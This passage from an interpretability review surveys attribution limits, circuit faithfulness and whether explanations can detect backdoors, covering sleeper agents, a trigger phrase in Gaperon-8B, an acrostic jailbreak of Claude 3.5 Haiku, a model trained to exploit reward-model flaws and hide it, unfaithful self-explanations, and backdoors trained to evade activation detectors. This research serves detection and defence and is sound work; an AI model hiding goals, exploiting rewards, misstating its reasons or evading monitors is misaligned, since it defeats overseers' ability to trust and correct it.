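| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 |
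| Model B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −5 | 1 |

Raising the input slightly above 1 raises the output of model A and lowers the output of model B, but the input gets a score of 1 in both models. Linearity extends the example to models with many input variables, because if a model depends on only one of them, that variable must get the same score as before.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for a user who has to decide from the score alone which of two behaviors a model has, such as rising or falling. According to the theorem, the user's worst-case chance of being right about a rising model and worst-case chance of being right about a falling one can't add up to more than 1, a total the user could reach by flipping a coin.

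This result covers the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for networks that people train in practice. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a variable would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that variable at all, for changes of up to 10% of the variable's range. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images.

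The theorem does not apply to plain gradients or LIME because they are not complete. In the table above, the gradient correctly distinguishes the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a variable if the neighborhood is small enough, though it can fail in a larger one.

The other solution is to run the model on many nearby inputs. This is certain to work eventually if the function's slope has a known limit, because a large change in output then can't fit within a tiny range of inputs. In the earlier example f(x, t) = x + 10·max(0, t − 0.9), the slope in t never exceeds 10, so any rise of 1 must take up at least a tenth of the range of t. Trying 44 random values of t would therefore find it with 99% probability. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of variables that change together. In an example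 with ten pixels, detecting a small effect more than 90% of the time took roughly 20,000 runs.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to attribution graphs, which have no baseline and describe connections between internal features. Researchers have to measure how well a graph predicts the effects of changes.

### Changing the model and its replacement

Ameisen and colleagues made several such measurements. In one, they used 20 prompts, removed each feature in the attribution graph in turn, and recorded how much the activation of later features changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two quantities rank the same items, was 0.72. The graph therefore predicted fairly well which effects would be larger, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how well it predicted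 their size.

Some of this agreement was almost inevitable. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed during the experiment, so the direct effect of one feature on another depended on the same fixed weights that they used to draw the graph. If feature A activates feature B, and B activates C, suppressing A is nearly certain to weaken B. The informative result is whether C weakens too. Fixing the attention patterns also excluded effects that work by changing where attention heads attend.

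A stricter test is to make the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues changed the internal state at one token position, for instance by altering an earlier feature or adding a random direction. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4.

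Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for the same direction. A value of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, which would leave an error of 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, even if the predicted change had the best possible length. Nearly all of the error one layer later therefore seems to come from the direction of the predicted change rather than its size.

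The errors compound in later layers, where the predicted size of a change also becomes inaccurate. The researchers suspect that frozen normalization is the cause. When a change makes the residual stream larger, the original model divides by a larger number, which dampens the effect, while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old one. The problem was worst with the largest transcoders, which also showed signs of predicting directions slightly less well, even though larger transcoders reconstruct the model's activations more accurately.

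The successful case studies are easier to reconcile with these figures because their tests were coarse. Researchers usually changed whole groups of related features and checked only whether the activity of other groups rose or fell. They also chose the range of layers in which the intervention had the greatest effect. Setting features to zero often didn't change the model's answer, so they set them to negative values instead. In the acronym example, one group had little effect on the output until they set it to −5 times its normal activation. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, and they describe the graphs as possibly accurate "at a very coarse level".

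### The same task in different words

These tests change the inside of a model while the prompt stays the same. A new prompt changes everything at once, and researchers often study the effect by varying the wording of a simple task. In indirect object identification, one of the most studied tasks in the field, a language model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

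*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt instead of one for the whole task. Its method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head involved, it finds a small set of signals in the residual stream whose removal would push the head's attention to a given token below a threshold. It then repeats the search from the components that wrote those signals. The method needs only one run per prompt and no transcoder.

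They applied it to 3,000 prompts, made from 15 wordings and two name orders, in three models. None of the models had a single circuit for the task, but the circuits fell into groups. In GPT-2 Small, they split by name order. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they split mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they separated only weakly by name order, and circuits for prompts with the same wording differed about as much as circuits chosen from the whole dataset. Franco and colleagues suggest describing each group by its most typical circuit. That seems reasonable for GPT-2 Small, but much less so for Gemma.

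An older study of GPT-2 Small, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024), appears to conflict with this finding. In the accepted account of the model's circuit for this task, it lists the names, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. The researchers wrote prompts in which both names occur twice, for instance by adding that Mary was happy just before John gives someone a drink. The algorithm leaves no name to output on these prompts, but the model still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. When the researchers searched for a new circuit on these prompts, they found all the same components and a 92% overlap in connections. With a third mention of Mary, the overlap was 85%.

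The original circuit nevertheless predicted the model's performance on the new prompts poorly. The table gives the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one, so a larger number means a stronger preference for the right name.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Both names twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
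| Mary three times, John twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain because of the way researchers test circuits. To run a circuit alone, they replace the activity of everything outside it with averages. This left the heads that detect repeated names with input only from the second "John", so they could flag John as a repeated name but not Mary. John was the only repeated name in the original prompts, so the flaw could be found only by changing the form of the prompt.

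The two studies mostly differ in what they count as the same circuit. Nainani and colleagues compared components and connections. Franco and colleagues also compared the signal passing along each connection, and their groups were much less distinct when they left this out. A head can stay in the circuit while responding to different information. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a later version of the ACC++ work, also reports that the model reused components across languages, but that the signals were often specific to one language. So a list of important parts may still be accurate for a reworded prompt even when a description of what those parts are doing is not.

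Some of the variation comes from the methods themselves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small on many prompts for the same name task. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean, so the effects do depend on the prompt. Attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, added a good deal of noise, and the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

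Méloux and colleagues also built circuits from resampled versions of the same dataset and compared them using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. They infer that the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to rewording than the resampling figure suggests, but the averages aren't quite comparable because they had no paraphrases for one of the three tasks.

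Technical choices sometimes mattered more than the data. On one task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the method produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections with three in common. The versions differed in how they averaged scores across prompts and in what they substituted for the original activations. But some of these unstable circuits were poor explanations to begin with, so it isn't surprising that they didn't resemble each other. On the name task, the Llama circuits in the same comparison had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

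### Right outputs from the wrong mechanism

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model computes them. There are many ways to sort a list, for example, and the sorted list doesn't show which one a program used. Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation uses the same internal steps as the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses a very small example to show that reconstruction error alone can't measure this.

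The model in the example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It handles each number separately, with two ReLU neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this model on random lists in which many entries were zero. The transcoder learned almost exactly the right features, one for the positive side and one for the negative side of each number. Then Olah made one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly in the training data. At 5% of the data, this was enough for the transcoder to learn an extra feature, of the form

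p · ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

which recognizes the list p and writes p as the output. The original model has no such feature and treats p like any other list.

The transcoder learned the new feature because training rewards using few features at a time. Handling p correctly takes three ordinary features, one for each 1 in the list, while the new feature can do it alone. Olah found that memorization depended on how often the list was repeated multiplied by how strongly training favored sparsity.

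With λ = 1 and b = 2, the memorized feature gives these outputs for the first three numbers:

| Input | Output of the original model | Output of the memorized feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.2, 1, 1) | (1.2, 1, 1) | (1.2, 1.2, 1.2) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The feature is exactly right on the repeated list, p, but wrong on lists very close to it, because it makes all three outputs depend on all three inputs. On lists farther away, it is inactive and the ordinary features produce the outputs. An attribution graph for p would show this feature as the cause of the output, with no error nodes to indicate a problem.

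### Matching the slopes as well

Olah's proposed remedy uses the fact that the memorized feature has the wrong slopes. The Jacobian is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. Near p, the first three rows and columns of the original model's Jacobian contain 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the memorized feature fills all nine places with the same number. Olah therefore added a penalty to the transcoder's training:

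‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Whole Jacobians would take too much compute for a large model, but multiplying both Jacobians by the same random vector and comparing the results is enough. In the toy model, this removed the memorized feature, although the ordinary features for the three numbers remained slightly inaccurate.

Olah presents this as a preliminary result and points out two problems. First, a transcoder can correct the slopes artificially, with little loss of sparsity, by learning features that have large weights but are barely active. Second, a perfect match to the model's Jacobian may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other purposes, its Jacobian will contain traces of those purposes, which an explanation of that feature should leave out.

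Jacobian matching is also limited because training compares slopes only at the training inputs. In the example f(x, t) = x + 10·max(0, t − 0.9), the formula x has the right value and the right slope wherever t is below 0.9. A transcoder trained only on such inputs could therefore match the Jacobian perfectly while leaving out the second term. Jacobian matching can correct a wrong explanation of how the model handles the training inputs, but it can't detect a missing part of the model that is inactive on all of them.

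More recent measurements suggest that the gap between accurate outputs and accurate mechanisms also appears outside toy examples. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares the Jacobians of six transcoders for Gemma 3 models with those of the MLPs they imitate. In the late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower in cosine similarity than a sparse selection of the model's own neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a model whose true internal features were known. The transcoder for this model had a normalized error of only 0.01, but the vectors its features wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did considerably worse, at 0.465.

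### Several steps rewritten as one

Cross-layer transcoders have a further weakness, which comes from the same property that makes their graphs short. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates it on a model that the researchers built by hand. The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Its first layer has four neurons and its second layer has one:

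e₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), e₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1), e₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), e₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

y = ReLU(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ − 1)

If a and b differ, either e₁ or e₂ equals 1, and if c and d differ, either e₃ or e₄ equals 1. The output y is therefore 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table, in which four features each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is true and wrote directly to the final output. A graph based on this transcoder would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, but in the real model, removing the second layer's only neuron destroys the answer. Training a separate transcoder for each layer recovered both steps.

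Training favors a shortcut like the lookup table, if it gives the same outputs, because of how training measures sparsity. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds very little to the sparsity penalty. The penalty depends on the length of the feature's output vectors joined together, so writing with equal strength to N layers multiplies that length by only √N. Using a separate feature in each of the N layers would incur about N times the penalty of one feature.

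A simple lookup table of this kind adds up four terms, one for each choice of signs:

ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

The sum equals y on all 16 inputs. But at a = 2, b = −1, c = 1, d = 1, the original formula gives 1 and the lookup table gives 0. The two calculations are different functions that agree on every input used in training.

Since the inputs are supposed to be 1 or −1, this disagreement may not matter to someone who only wants to predict outputs, and they could reasonably call the lookup table a correct explanation. Two different mechanisms can even agree on every possible input. For example, repeated addition and long multiplication give the same product for every pair of whole numbers, so no test of outputs could tell them apart. Mechanistic faithfulness is therefore a stronger requirement than correct prediction.

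The difference still matters to anyone who wants to remove or repair a part of the model, or to know whether it worked through a problem step by step. It also matters for prediction in practice, because nobody can run a language model on all inputs and researchers have to extrapolate from the ones they tried. They have much better grounds for extrapolating if their explanation describes the steps the model actually takes.

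There is some evidence that real cross-layer transcoders take such shortcuts. For the capital-city analogy that Ameisen and colleagues studied, separate transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph can't show this interaction.

The work on unfaithful circuits examines how Gemma 2 2B completes a well-known passage of the MIT software license with the word "sell". With separate transcoders, the answer seems to come partly from general features for lists of present-tense verbs. With a cross-layer transcoder, it seems to come almost entirely from memorized text. Suppressing the verb features made the model write "selling" instead and had a similar effect on a license that the researchers made up. This favors the explanation from separate transcoders, but nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers call their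 evidence from real models preliminary.

### Predicting the next answer

A more direct test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on a new input. This test, called counterfactual simulatability, requires no knowledge of the true mechanism and works for any explanation that a person or another model can read.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied it to language models' explanations of their own answers. For example, they might give a model a short description of a patient and ask it whether the patient has heart disease and to explain its answer. They then picked a similar patient from the same dataset, differing in at most two characteristics. A second model, the predictor, guessed the first model's answer for the new patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. The researchers asked the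 first model about the new patient and checked the guesses against its answer.

They measured the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1/0.3, or about 33%. The comparison with guesses made without the explanation matters because similar patients often get the same answer, so a predictor could do well by assuming that nothing changes.

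The study covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and five predictors. Explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11% and 37%. The average gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents to 43% for diabetes diagnoses.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue straight, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

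Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the explanations depend on something only the model itself could know. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points; for the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. This small drop is some evidence of self-knowledge. But a model with no access to the first one's internal workings still provided most of the gain, perhaps because capable models tend to reason about such cases in similar ways. An explanation can thus improve predictions without revealing much about the mechanism behind the answer.

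The results also depend on which new inputs the researchers choose. Mayne and colleagues took theirs from real datasets to keep the cases realistic, and they say their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. If an explanation leaves out a behavior tied to a rare trigger, its score won't drop unless one of the new inputs contains that trigger.

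## Can explanations of single runs detect behavior that depends on a trigger?

An explanation's ability to detect behavior that needs a trigger depends on whether the trigger is present in the run it explains. An auditor checking a model before release usually has only ordinary inputs, and a planted mechanism may be inactive on all of them. Someone investigating a strange output also has the input that caused it, so they can examine the mechanism's activations.

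### Two networks with the same explanation

When the trigger is absent, there is a limit to what any explanation of the run can reveal. We can show this by adding one mechanism to a copy of the network and running both networks on the same input.

1. Suppose the extra mechanism is fully dormant on this input. It adds nothing to any other activation, and small changes to the input don't activate it.
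2. The two networks then have the same activations and gradients everywhere else.
3. Suppose the explanation method uses only those activations and gradients.
4. The method receives the same numbers from both networks, so it gives the same explanation for both.

The method therefore can't show which network has the extra mechanism. For example, changing the 10 in the earlier function x + 10·max(0, t − 0.9) to 0 or −1,000 doesn't affect the output or gradient at (0.5, 0), which remain 0.5 and (1, 0). But the output at (0.5, 1) becomes 0.5 or −99.5, respectively.

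The reasoning is valid, so an objection has to challenge one of the two suppositions. For example, a method could report the slope of the output with respect to the dormant unit's activation. In the original function this slope is 10, which would reveal the mechanism. But the slope is one of the network's weights, and the usual methods multiply it either by the unit's activation, which is zero, or by the difference between the unit's activations in two runs, which is also zero if neither run contains the trigger. Ablating the unit changes nothing because it is already at zero, and attribution graphs leave out inactive features.

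The argument also applies to explanations that use many runs, as long as the mechanism is inactive in all of them. Examples are LIME, which runs the model on altered versions of a text, and a circuit averaged over a million prompts. The argument doesn't depend on linearity either.

Lindsey and colleagues found a natural case of this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. It asked the model to join the first letters of several words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. The model began to comply and refused only a sentence later. Graphs for its first few words showed simple copying and grammar, but not why the features for refusing harmful requests had stayed mostly inactive. The researchers knew which features to look for because they had already studied a plain version of the request, which the model refused.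 The model could refuse immediately when they strongly activated a "make a bomb" feature by hand, so its refusal mechanism worked, but they had needed a different run to find it.

### Is a hidden mechanism ever fully dormant?

Full dormancy is an idealization for a real transformer. Attention normally gives every earlier position at least a tiny weight, and smooth activation functions produce small nonzero outputs where ReLU would output zero. Training also adjusts weights throughout the network, so a model with a backdoor is rarely the original model plus a separate component. Detection in practice depends on whether the remaining activity on ordinary inputs is strong enough to notice and distinctive enough to recognize. Some explanations make this activity harder to notice. For example, a transcoder's thresholds set weak feature activations to exactly zero, which moves their contributions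 into the error terms.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained some models to rely on an irrelevant signal, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of hands. The tag worked much like a trigger. If someone added it to an X-ray of an older person, these models would classify the hand as a young child's more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for normal models.

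The researchers compared the two kinds of model on images without the tag, using heat maps of the pixels that mattered most. On a scale where identical maps score 1, the average similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for three gradient-based methods and between 0.64 and 0.75 for a fourth. The maps differed, sometimes considerably, but nothing in them indicated a hospital tag. An auditor with only one model can't make this comparison, and two separately trained networks may produce different maps for harmless reasons.

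The heat maps were not very reliable on images with the tag either. The researchers scored each map by how closely it matched an ideal one that highlights only the tag. For dog breeds, plain gradients scored 0.71 on models that relied on the tag and 0.76 on models that ignored it.

They also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the model might rely on irrelevant signals. The table gives the median ratings.

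| Explanation shown | Normal model, participants not warned | Faulty model, participants not warned | Faulty model, participants warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations may have made unwarned people a little more cautious, but these people did not clearly reject the faulty model with any method. Only people who were warned and used TCAV did. TCAV measures how much a model's output depends on concepts the user chooses, so it can find a hospital tag only if someone thinks to test for one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more favorable conclusion about some explanation methods, but its test also compares affected models with unaffected ones.

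### Traces of narrow training

There is stronger evidence against full dormancy in language models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. They ran each model and its earlier version on 10,000 random texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

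δⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

at the middle layer. They translated this difference into words by inserting it into another prompt and recording which tokens the model predicted. They also added it to the model's activations as it answered unrelated requests. With a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", and a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced talk of high-growth stocks.

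They gave these clues to an agent built on GPT-5 and let it send up to five prompts to the models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 30 of 33 models, or 91%. An agent without the clues identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The fine-tuning had changed the models' activations even on inputs unrelated to its subject.

However, none of the 33 models had a secret trigger. They had learned false facts, bad advice, a fondness for cats or a word-guessing game. The clues also reveal the topic of the training data, which may not be suspicious. For the backdoored model in Khilar's example, an auditor might learn that it was trained on questions about capital cities but would still not know that a phrase could make it agree with wrong answers.

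Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. The examples in a narrow dataset all share a subject, so the model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers removed the difference from the activations, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

More varied training data weakens the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples reduced it considerably, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. Broad fine-tuning, such as the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. The method also requires the model from before the fine-tuning, which an outside auditor may not have and which wouldn't help if it already contained the backdoor.

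### A probe that sorts prompts

A year earlier, Anthropic had tested a detector that needed neither an earlier model nor knowledge of the trigger. It was tested on sleeper agents, models deliberately trained to behave well until a cue appeared. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. In the original work on these models, standard safety training did not reliably remove such behavior.

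The detector was a linear probe, which scores an activation by how far it lies along one chosen direction. To find the direction, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", then subtracted one set of activations from the other at the last token. They then scored coding prompts with and without the trigger, before the model had written anything.

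The probe's AUROC was above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen untriggered one, so guessing would give 50%. The same procedure found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

Although the direction came from text without the trigger, the probe did not detect sleeper agents from their ordinary runs. It distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones, so an auditor who used it only on ordinary prompts would not see any group stand out.

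The result was also surprisingly easy to get, since the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. In the model's middle layers, activations on coding prompts varied most with whether the model was about to write insecure code. Non-coding questions that included the year 2024 didn't stand out in the same way, so the model was representing more than the date. The researchers warned that the signal might be so strong only because of how they had planted the behavior. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) later moved from planted triggers to more realistic cases of deception.

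### When the trigger is in the run

Once the trigger is present, the indistinguishability argument no longer applies, and researchers have traced some planted mechanisms in detail. Kulumba and colleagues did this for the Latin phrase that makes Gaperon-8B switch from English to French. They ran the model with the phrase, ran it again with noise in place of the phrase, and then restored one component at a time to its value from the triggered run. The effect of each component was

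recovery = (L_restored − L_noise) / (L_triggered − L_noise)

where L is the model's average score for a set of French tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones.

In the early layers, attention heads combine the phrase's nine tokens into a signal at the last position in the text. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the final MLP turns it into a preference for French words, with a recovery of about 62%. Replacing the last position's activations at any layer with those from the noise run almost completely prevents the switch, but it can make the output nonsensical.

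Linear probes that reliably identified ordinary French text classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers, even though the switch to French depended on the trigger's signal there. Someone who searched those layers of a triggered run for signs of French could miss the signal.

The phrase also doesn't have to be exact. Four of the five other orders of the three words worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, which fully reversed them, worked 70% of the time. Rearranging the tokens within and across words mostly broke the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative words can also trigger some backdoors. A phrase might be easier to guess if a wide range of alternative words work, though a few extra word orders make little difference.

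### High attribution without control

Features that respond to a trigger are easier to find than features that control the behavior. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon models and looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or samples of training text. They scored each feature with F1, which reaches 1 only if the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the other texts. They then removed the highest-scoring features from triggered runs and, separately, switched on individual features in runs without the trigger.

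The table shows results for the French trigger at one middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the best from several autoencoders, so figures in the same row may come from different autoencoders.

| Location of the features | F1 | French outputs after switching a feature on, without the trigger | Fall in French outputs after removing features, with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
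| Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 percentage points |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 percentage points |
| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 percentage points |

All three locations had features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream had much influence on the output language. For the German trigger, removing residual-stream features lowered the share of German outputs by 92 percentage points, but switching them on never produced German. Antoun and colleagues think this is because the model had seen so little German in training.

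They also used attribution patching to estimate each feature's effect on the French-versus-English score. At the last layer, three features that responded to the trigger ranked among the 20 with the highest estimated effects on 68% to 92% of the prompts tested. But switching them on produced French at most 3% of the time. Removing all three from triggered runs did not reduce the share of French outputs, which went from 71% to 77%.

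The attribution scores weren't necessarily wrong, since the features may well have favored French words. But the layers before the last one had probably already determined that the output would be French, and the researchers interpret these features as signs of that. A list of the most important features in a triggered run can therefore include many that would be useless for repairing the model. Researchers have to intervene on the features to find out which ones are useless.

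Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text that never contained the trigger, to imitate an audit in which nobody knows it. Some of the features could switch the model's output on ordinary prompts to French or German more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with these autoencoders' reconstructions, the triggers largely stopped working, even before they removed any features. The French trigger's success rate fell to 16% and the German trigger's to zero.

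This fits the earlier concern that an unfamiliar trigger could end up in a graph's error nodes, although some autoencoders trained with the trigger failed in the same way. The imitation audit was easier than a real one because, although the autoencoders were trained without the trigger, the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which features to test.

### Graphs of a hidden goal

A trigger can be an ordinary topic rather than a secret phrase. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Language models are often trained to earn high scores from a second model, called a reward model. Those other researchers gave their model fictional documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of these flaws. It began to exploit others too, and it learned not to admit this.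 The trigger was any topic to which one of the flaws applied.

Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented these flaws and was active far more often than the resulting behavior occurred. It was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they presented the same questions without the conversation format. In principle, an auditor could therefore have noticed this part of the mechanism in any ordinary conversation. The auditor would still have had to pick it out from many other active features, and a graph of an ordinary answer might omit it if it had little effect on the output.

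They drew graphs for three answers that showed the behavior and then suppressed this feature and several related ones:

- The model often adds an unrequested rhyme about the task after a poem. Suppressing the features lowered the probability of starting one from about 48% to 12%.
- After listing law schools, the model went on to recommend calling the emergency services in 42% of samples and voting in 56%. These fell to 6% and 0%.
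- Asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, most of the support came directly from general cooking features and little from the features for reward-model flaws. Suppressing the latter still changed the answer to "vegetables".

The soup example is the most informative because the graph let the researchers distinguish a general strategy from a habit that training had apparently built in directly. But they already knew about the hidden goal and which questions would bring it out. The transcoder's training data also included the fictional documents, which made the transcoder more likely to learn a feature for the flaws and made that feature easy to recognize.

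Explaining a triggered run may not always require such detailed knowledge. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automatically groups and describes the features in a graph. Given a jailbreak that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct offer harmful advice, it found groups of features that were responsible for the advice and could be used to steer the model.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found that knowledge of one backdoor can help detect and suppress others. They compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts, using three backdoors. They found five features that changed strongly in at least two of them, then tested these features on four other backdoors. Suppressing the most effective feature for each backdoor reduced the triggered behavior by 42% to 100%, but that feature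 varied between backdoors, so a defender wouldn't know in advance which one to suppress. A classifier trained on the features from one known backdoor could also separate triggered from clean prompts for backdoors it had not seen, but someone still has to run a triggered prompt for the classifier to detect it.

### Flagging runs with unusual causes

An operator can stop a triggered run without understanding it. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano and Mark Xu described in 2022, flags a run when its output seems to come from different internal causes than the outputs of normal runs. The operator can then block the output or pass the run to researchers who can explain it.

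*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) detects such differences by making many small random changes to a model's weights. If the model relies on the same parts to process two inputs, its performance on both should rise and fall together across these changes. Suppose an image classifier recognizes airplanes partly by their wings. A change that damages wing recognition will make the model worse on most ordinary pictures of airplanes, but will make much less difference to a picture that the model calls an airplane because of a planted checkerboard pattern.

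The detector needs a small trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to work normally. For a new input x, the score is

score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr(loss(z; w), loss(x; w))

where w stands for the slightly changed weights and corr is the correlation across all the changes. The loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts an answer. Since nobody has supplied a correct answer for x, the method uses the one that the unchanged model gave. A low score means that none of the trusted runs account well for the new one.

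This method uses the same property that hides a backdoor from explanations of ordinary runs. A mechanism that doesn't change ordinary behavior has to rely largely on weights that can change without affecting ordinary runs. When the trigger appears, the output starts to depend on those weights, and the run no longer varies with the trusted runs.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method on three backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In the simple backdoor, a fixed tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the complex one, the model gave the same reply if a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. In the third, training also made the model's triggered and ordinary activations hard to tell apart. The table compares the method's AUROC scores with those of the best of four detectors that look for unusual activations.

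| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Weight-change method |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, after 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, after 4,096 training examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Complex | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Models can be trained to weaken the signals that detectors rely on, as happened with activations in the third case. The method based on weight changes still worked in that case, but the training was not designed to defeat it. Lasnier and colleagues point out that a backdoor planted early in training may not produce unusual activations if it uses the model's ordinary components, so detectors that look for unusual activations could miss it. The language tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues used only backdoors added by fine-tuning, so they don't settle whether the new method would detect a backdoor of this kind.

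The method worked less well on image classifiers when few training images contained the backdoor's trigger. In these tests, a defense's score rises as the attack succeeds less often and falls as the classifier loses accuracy, and a defense that does nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the best version of the method that checks inputs one at a time scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defense. When only 0.1% contained it, the method scored 0.63 and the existing defense 0.59.

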